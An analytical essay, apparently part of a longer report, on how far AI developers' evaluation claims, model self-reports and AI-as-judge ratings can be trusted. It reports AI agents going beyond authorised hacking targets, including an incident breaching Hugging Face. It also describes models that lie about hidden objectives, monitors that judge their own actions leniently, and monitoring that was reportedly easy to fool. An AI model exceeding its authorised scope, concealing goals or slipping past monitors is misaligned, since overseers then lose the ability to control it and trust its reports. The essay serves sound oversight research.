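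OpenAI's other claim, which reflects well on the company, is that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also says that, while investigating, it used hindsight to make its monitor better at spotting the behaviour seen in the incident. If the deployed system includes those changes, it was tested partly on the case it had been adjusted to catch. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and nobody acted effectively on the signs in May.

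According to The Decoder, METR had earlier said that a full investigation of such an incident, which might take weeks or months, should have outsiders examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. The public still has only OpenAI's answers to these two questions.

OpenAI has offered one piece of evidence that its fixes are working, the results of a new test it built based on the incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task, which may lead it to go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so in 48% of cases when run without production safeguards, and Astra did so in none. However, the UK AI Security Institute later found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

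Both results may be correct, since the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI has been training its newer models to avoid the kind of behaviour seen in July, and a model can learn to behave well in one familiar situation without becoming more restrained in general. Either way, this self-report was more misleading than the ARC-AGI-3 table, because a reader who relied on the 0% would have expected the opposite of what the institute found. The ARC-AGI-3 table, once corrected, still showed that Astra was much better than Sol.

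### How many results anyone has checked

These cases are exceptions, because most published results never get a second test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected almost 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the nearly 50,000 pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a score.

Much of the data comes from public leaderboards, so the single party is often an outsider, and the 98.2% figure is not the share of developers' claims that are unchecked. Scores that only the developer had reported were most common on benchmarks for agents, at 15.1%, and on general ones, at 12.5%. On safety benchmarks the figure was 0.8%, but this offers limited reassurance because many of the safety tests in system cards are private and probably don't appear in a collection of public benchmarks.

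When more than one party reported a result, their scores often differed. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of scores in which different organisations had used the same measure on the same model and benchmark. In 94 of those groups, the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. In Epoch's comparison, by contrast, no gap reached three points. The threshold doesn't account for chance, however, and the organisations may have used different settings, as happened with o3 and Astra. Disagreements are therefore worth investigating, but they only sometimes indicate that somebody exaggerated.

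Readers usually can't find the cause of a difference between a developer's score and an outsider's. The collection had scores from both for 180 pairs. The outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on the length of the model's answers, and the developers had filled in none.

Epoch's eight matches would not prove much about the unchecked claims even if its comparisons were a random sample of everything developers publish and Epoch would have noticed any false score. If 31% of all claims were false, eight random checks would still find nothing wrong about 5% of the time.

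The larger problem is that the checked claims aren't a random sample. Outsiders mostly check what is easy to check, and developers know in advance what that is. Epoch's GPQA result is equally probable whether a developer is always honest or honest only when it expects someone to rerun the test, so readers can't use it to tell which kind of developer made the claims about private tests and internal records.

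In nearly every case above where a check found a problem, the developer's number came from a real test. But it described a different model from the one on sale, came from a different harness from the one used for competitors, or covered a narrower situation than readers assumed. The sample is small, but it suggests that readers of an unchecked score should worry less about whether the company made it up than about exactly what the company measured.

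Outsiders could learn much more from the same number of checks if developers couldn't predict them. If a system card contains 50 claims and 10 are exaggerated, an assessor who picks 10 at random after publication, and can properly test whichever are picked, has about a 92% chance of catching at least one exaggeration, while one who tests the 10 easiest may catch none. Random checks would require a developer to open its private tests and records without knowing which ones the assessor will ask for. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the dates and agreed on the seven questions in advance.

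## When the AI system is the witness or the judge

Outsiders who can't see a company's records can still question its model. Anyone with a Claude account can ask Claude whether it is honest or would resist being shut down. Answers that match the system card don't independently confirm it, because the company that published the card also trained the model, and training shapes a model's answers about itself as much as its answers about chemistry.

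Those answers can be plainly false even when nobody wants them to be. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, often identified itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek gained nothing from the mistake. The model learned a wrong answer about itself as it might learn any other factual error, probably because its training data contained a lot of text that ChatGPT had produced.

### From the document to the answer

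Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, first released in January 2026, sets out the values and character the company trains Claude towards. In it, Anthropic describes Claude as honest and caring, for example, and asks it not to undermine human oversight. Anthropic also acknowledges that creating Claude inevitably shapes the model's "self-perception", and that a commercial incentive might affect which traits the company brings out.

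In the post announcing the document, Anthropic explains that Claude itself uses the constitution to produce training data. The path from the document to a model's answer therefore looks like this:

1. Anthropic's staff write a description of the model they want.
2. An existing Claude model turns the description into training material, including conversations, responses that fit the values, and rankings of possible responses. Some of the material teaches the document itself.
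3. Anthropic trains a new model on this material.
4. A user asks the new model what it is like, and it answers in terms close to the document's.
5. The user compares the answer with Anthropic's description and finds that they agree.

The agreement in step 5 is to be expected even if the description is false, because steps 2 and 3 can teach a model to describe itself as honest without making it honest. They may also make it honest, as Anthropic intends, but nobody can tell from the answer which happened.

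Suppose that 99% of honest models trained this way would call themselves honest, and so would 95% of dishonest ones. The answer "I am honest" then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.04, so a reader who was 70% confident that the model is honest should move to 71%. If the model instead answered that it was dishonest, the ratio would be 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2, and the reader should drop to 32%. The imbalance doesn't depend much on these invented percentages. Training made the first answer almost certain whether or not the model is honest, so it is weak evidence, but an answer that training discouraged might be stronger evidence.

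The same applies when a model endorses the constitution. Anthropic hopes that Claude will "recognize much of itself" in later versions, and gives the practical reason that merely imposed values are likely to be brittle under pressure. That may be a good reason to train a model to agree, but the better the training works, the weaker the model's agreement is as evidence that the document is right.

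Claude models have also helped write it, commenting on drafts and often supplying first-draft text. If a later model finds the wording natural, that may be partly because an earlier model with similar training wrote some of it.

Anthropic says it wants to know if Claude disagrees with the constitution after reflection. An objection would usually be better evidence than praise, for the same reason that a company's admission is better evidence than its praise of itself. However, Anthropic also tells Claude in the constitution to feel free to question and challenge anything in it, so a model that had absorbed the document well might produce some mild criticism. An objection that nothing in the training invited would be stronger evidence.

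An honest model could also give a false account of its own values if it has no way to find out what they are. The constitution allows that models may have flawed values "possibly without even being aware of this themselves".

### Questions with known answers

A self-report adds information only if the model would have answered differently had the fact it describes been different. Ethan Perez and Robert Long suggested a way to encourage such self-reports in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023). They wanted to know whether AI systems have states such as consciousness or desires, but thought models' existing statements were poor evidence because models learn from human writing how people talk about such states.

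They proposed training a model on many questions about itself that researchers can check by observing what it does, such as how it would reply to a certain prompt or whether it can solve a certain problem. The developer would avoid training it towards any particular answer to the questions of real interest. If the model learned to answer the checkable questions by consulting its own internal states, it might use the same ability on the uncheckable ones. Researchers could then ask those and see whether the answers stayed consistent across different wordings and between similar models, and whether they matched what was happening inside the network.

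In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether models could predict features of their own replies, such as the second character. After training, Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on records of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. Llama could probably use some information about itself that was not in the records. The researchers got this result on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

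In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues studied questions closer to safety researchers' concerns. They trained models to prefer risky choices, using examples that never described the preference in words, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Other models, trained to write insecure code, reported that their code was insecure. No document contained these descriptions for the models to repeat, so the self-reports must have come from the trained behaviour in some way.

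Training can also improve a model's self-reports. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Daniel Tan trained a model to admit factual errors, then gave it tasks with a hidden second objective. When asked about hidden objectives, it nearly always admitted them, while the model without this training lied. The training had carried over to a different kind of question. But the researchers had given the model its hidden objective in writing, so it only had to report something it could read.

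If a goal emerged by accident during training, nobody would have written it down, so researchers would have no record to check the model's report against. A model that answers checkable questions accurately could still misreport such a goal for three reasons. It may have answered the checkable questions from general knowledge about similar models, which wouldn't help with an unusual fault of its own. It may have no access to the goal and rely on its developer's description instead. Or it may be hiding the goal and answering truthfully only where researchers can check, as a dishonest developer might.

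Asking the same question in several ways can at least expose unstable answers. Cameron Berg, Diogo de Lucena and Judd Rosenblatt did this in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025). In the control conditions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported having experiences 0 to 2% of the time. After a prompt told them to focus on their own focus, they reported experiences 100% of the time. The prompt may have created the state that the models then reported, but a simpler explanation is that it changed the kind of text they produced. Either way, someone who asked only once would have got a confident answer that a different prompt could reverse.

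### Changing the model's internal state

Researchers can create an internal state in a model themselves, so that they have a known answer to check the model's report against. Jack Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activity in a model as it processed a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added the pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, told the model that he might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. He counted the answer as correct only if the model reported a thought and identified the concept before writing anything that would give the concept away.

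Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, noticed an injected thought about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, so a report of an injected thought has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.2 / 0.03, or about 7. That is higher than the ratio for the outside safety test in the earlier examples. But the model missed about 80% of injections, so a denial has a ratio of about 0.8, which is only weak evidence that nothing was injected.

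People usually want reassurance from a model's statement that it has no hidden goal. If models detect their hidden goals no better than Opus 4.1 detected injected thoughts, that statement provides almost none, even when the model is trying to be honest.

The 20% rate also comes from the best injection strength and location that Lindsey found. The model did not detect weak injections, and very strong ones made its answers confused. Reporting the 20% figure therefore has some of the same problem as reporting the best of many test scores.

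In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, it more often said the word was intentional, and sometimes made up a reason for it. The model's answer did therefore depend on its internal activity, but this also means that anyone who can alter that activity can make a model give a false account of its own intentions.

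Critics have proposed other explanations for the successes. Injecting a concept pushes a model towards related words, and a model that has just been asked about strange thoughts may produce those words without monitoring itself. The injection might also make the model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found that the injection didn't make the model answer yes.

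Tests by other researchers suggest that models detect less than they appear to. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Ely Hahami, Lavik Jain and Ishaan Sinha (2025) got the same 20% from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than Opus 4.1. Its performance collapsed when they changed the task slightly, for example by asking only whether there had been an injection. It is hard to see how a model could reliably identify an injected thought but not tell whether there was one. In *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) studied larger open models and concluded that the models have some direct access to the disturbance but can detect only that something is odd. When asked what the thought was, the models tended to guess common words such as "apple".

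How often a model reports an injection also depends on the information about introspection in its prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into a version of Qwen, another open model. The model reported them in 0.3% of trials. When they added accurate information to the prompt about how models might introspect, the rate rose to about 40%, while false alarms rose by less than one percentage point. Signs of the injection were present inside the network in both cases, so the model's usual denials came from something other than a lack of information about the injection. Training is an obvious possible cause, since developers often teach models to deny having inner states.

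Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) used a different kind of test in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* and found no evidence of self-knowledge. They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was better and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. The answers looked like introspection only because similar models have learned similar grammar.

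Together, the evidence suggests that models have some access to their internal states, but that it is narrow and unreliable. These experiments all involved states that researchers had planted or could measure, which let them calculate error rates. Nobody has comparable figures for models' statements about their own honesty or long-term goals. Such a statement in a system card is best read mainly as a record of how the developer trained the model to talk.

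### Models as graders

Developers use models as judges more often than as witnesses, because people can't read millions of answers. A judging model may compare two replies, score an essay or look for misconduct in a transcript. Many of the scores in system cards depend on these judgments, so the judge's errors carry over into the scores.

The best-studied fault is self-preference bias, a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than it deserves. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found signs of it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023). GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the researchers had too little data to be sure that the other two did.

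Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng linked models' bias toward their own writing to self-recognition in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of other models or people 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained models to get better at this, the models' preference for their own work grew too. The same year, Koki Wataoka and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. They found that AI judges prefer text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it, and a model's own text usually is. If this explanation is right, hiding the author's name won't reduce the bias.

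A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), by Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where the correct answer is known. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, mostly because those answers were better. But they were also more likely than weaker models to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. Letting the judge reason at length before deciding reduced this problem.

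A model's bias toward its own answers is hard to notice in ordinary use, because a good judge will usually be right about its own answers. Suppose a model compares its answers with a rival's on 100 questions and picks its own 70 times. If people would have picked the model's answer 68 times, the bias is small, but if they would have picked it 50 times, the bias accounts for the model's entire apparent lead. The model's score is 70 in both cases, so someone has to collect human judgements to tell them apart.

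In *Play Favorites*, Evangelia Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges favour their own answers, using expert ratings of more than 5,000 answers and nine models as judges. After allowing for real differences in quality, they found that some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave their own answers higher scores. These judges also favoured other models from the same family, so a developer can't solve the problem by having its previous model grade its new one.

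The bias can affect safety monitoring too. Dipika Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to judge whether an action was risky or correct. The models were more lenient when the action appeared in the conversation as something they had just done than when a user presented the same action for review. Telling them that the action was theirs did not by itself have this effect. Tests in which a user presents the action may therefore overstate how strictly a monitor reviews its own work.

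Monitoring figures are hard to interpret even without that bias. Anthropic published some for its own agents in September 2026, in the post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an online monitor checked more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people saw about 50 of them.

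A block rate that low would result if the agents nearly always behaved well, but also if the monitor missed most of what they did wrong. In March, METR had found simple ways to fool part of Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic could distinguish the two explanations by planting bad actions among the real ones and publishing the share that its monitors caught. The 50 transcripts that people read each week can't be used to distinguish them, because automated systems chose those transcripts.

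### The R&D Automation Index

The same post introduced Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the models were judging their own importance. It reported that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that, according to Mint, runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4 and none was at AL5.

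Epoch's scale gives the index an outside definition, but Claude models still had to apply it. They used internal records such as Slack messages to decide whether the human direction in each case was close enough for AL3 or loose enough for AL4. Two careful people could easily disagree about that.

Small errors in separating AL3 from AL4 could change the headline figure a lot, because most of the work is at AL3. If 26% of the work is at AL4 and at least 90% is at AL3 or above, at least 64% is at AL3. Suppose the true figures were 10% at AL4 and 80% at AL3. A rater that wrongly promoted one AL3 task in five would add 16 points to the AL4 share and report 26%.

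The low figure for February partly counters this. If half of Anthropic's work had been at AL3 that month, a rater this lenient would have put at least 10% at AL4, but the index showed less than 1%. A constant bias therefore can't explain most of the rise unless hardly any work was collaborative in February, which seems unlikely.

A change in the rater's bias could still explain some of the rise in Claude's share. If Anthropic used a newer model to rate the later work, that model might have been more generous. The records may also have changed, because an agent that does more work leaves more text about what it did. A rater that reads the agent's own summary is relying on Claude as both witness and judge. A researcher who has the important idea away from the computer, however, may leave no record of it. Even an unbiased rater would then overestimate Claude's share, and the error would grow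 as agents did more of the writing.

Anthropic has mixed interests in the 26% figure. It is good advertising for Claude as a research assistant, and it supports the company's argument that AI development may need to slow down. But it also raises the question of whether Anthropic's models have become dangerous by the company's own standards. There is no obvious reason to think Anthropic wanted the figure to be as high as possible, so the main worry is an honest mistake that the method would not reveal.

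Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of a standard method. Neither Business Today nor Mint mentions any comparison with human ratings, so readers who know the index only from such coverage can't tell how often a person would have agreed with the models.

Several checks could help, and each would deal with a different source of error.

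| Check | Error it could reveal | Error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude rates the same work again | Random variation | Any consistent bias |
| Another company's model rates it | A preference peculiar to Claude | Biases that models share, and gaps in the records |
| One fixed model rates both February and August | A rater that became more generous | A bias that was there all along |
| People rate a random sample from the same records | Bias in the models' judgement | Gaps in the records |
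| Observers watch people and agents do a sample of tasks | Bias in judgement and gaps in the records | Changes in behaviour because someone is watching |

The first check is close to bootstrapping, since it tests Claude's ratings only against more of Claude's ratings. The last two would avoid this circularity if the people judged each task before seeing the model's rating. They wouldn't need to judge every task. If outsiders picked 200 tasks at random and the true share at AL4 was 26%, their estimate would usually be within about 6 points of it, which is close enough to rule out a true figure of 10%. Two people should rate each task, because if they often disagree, the boundary between AL3 and AL4 is too vague for any rater to give a precise percentage.

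Anthropic could also test the rater on cases with known answers, as Perez and Long proposed for self-reports. It could ask staff to do some tasks under close direction and others with only a general instruction, then check whether the rater could identify each kind from the records. The test would work better here than for consciousness or hidden goals, because the known cases would be the same kind of thing as the unknown ones.

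Anthropic plans for its embedded evaluators to monitor measures like this one, which may provide some outside checking. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, says other laboratories could reproduce the measure with third-party validation. But if those laboratories used their own models as raters, they could publish similar figures that were all too high for the same reason.

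METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models nearly twice as fast as before does not by itself show that Claude played a large role, because a company can also speed up by buying more computers or hiring more people. Claude's share of the work also doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude did 26% of the work in no time and nothing else changed, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Even with access to the company's records, they found it hard to say how much of the work Claude did.
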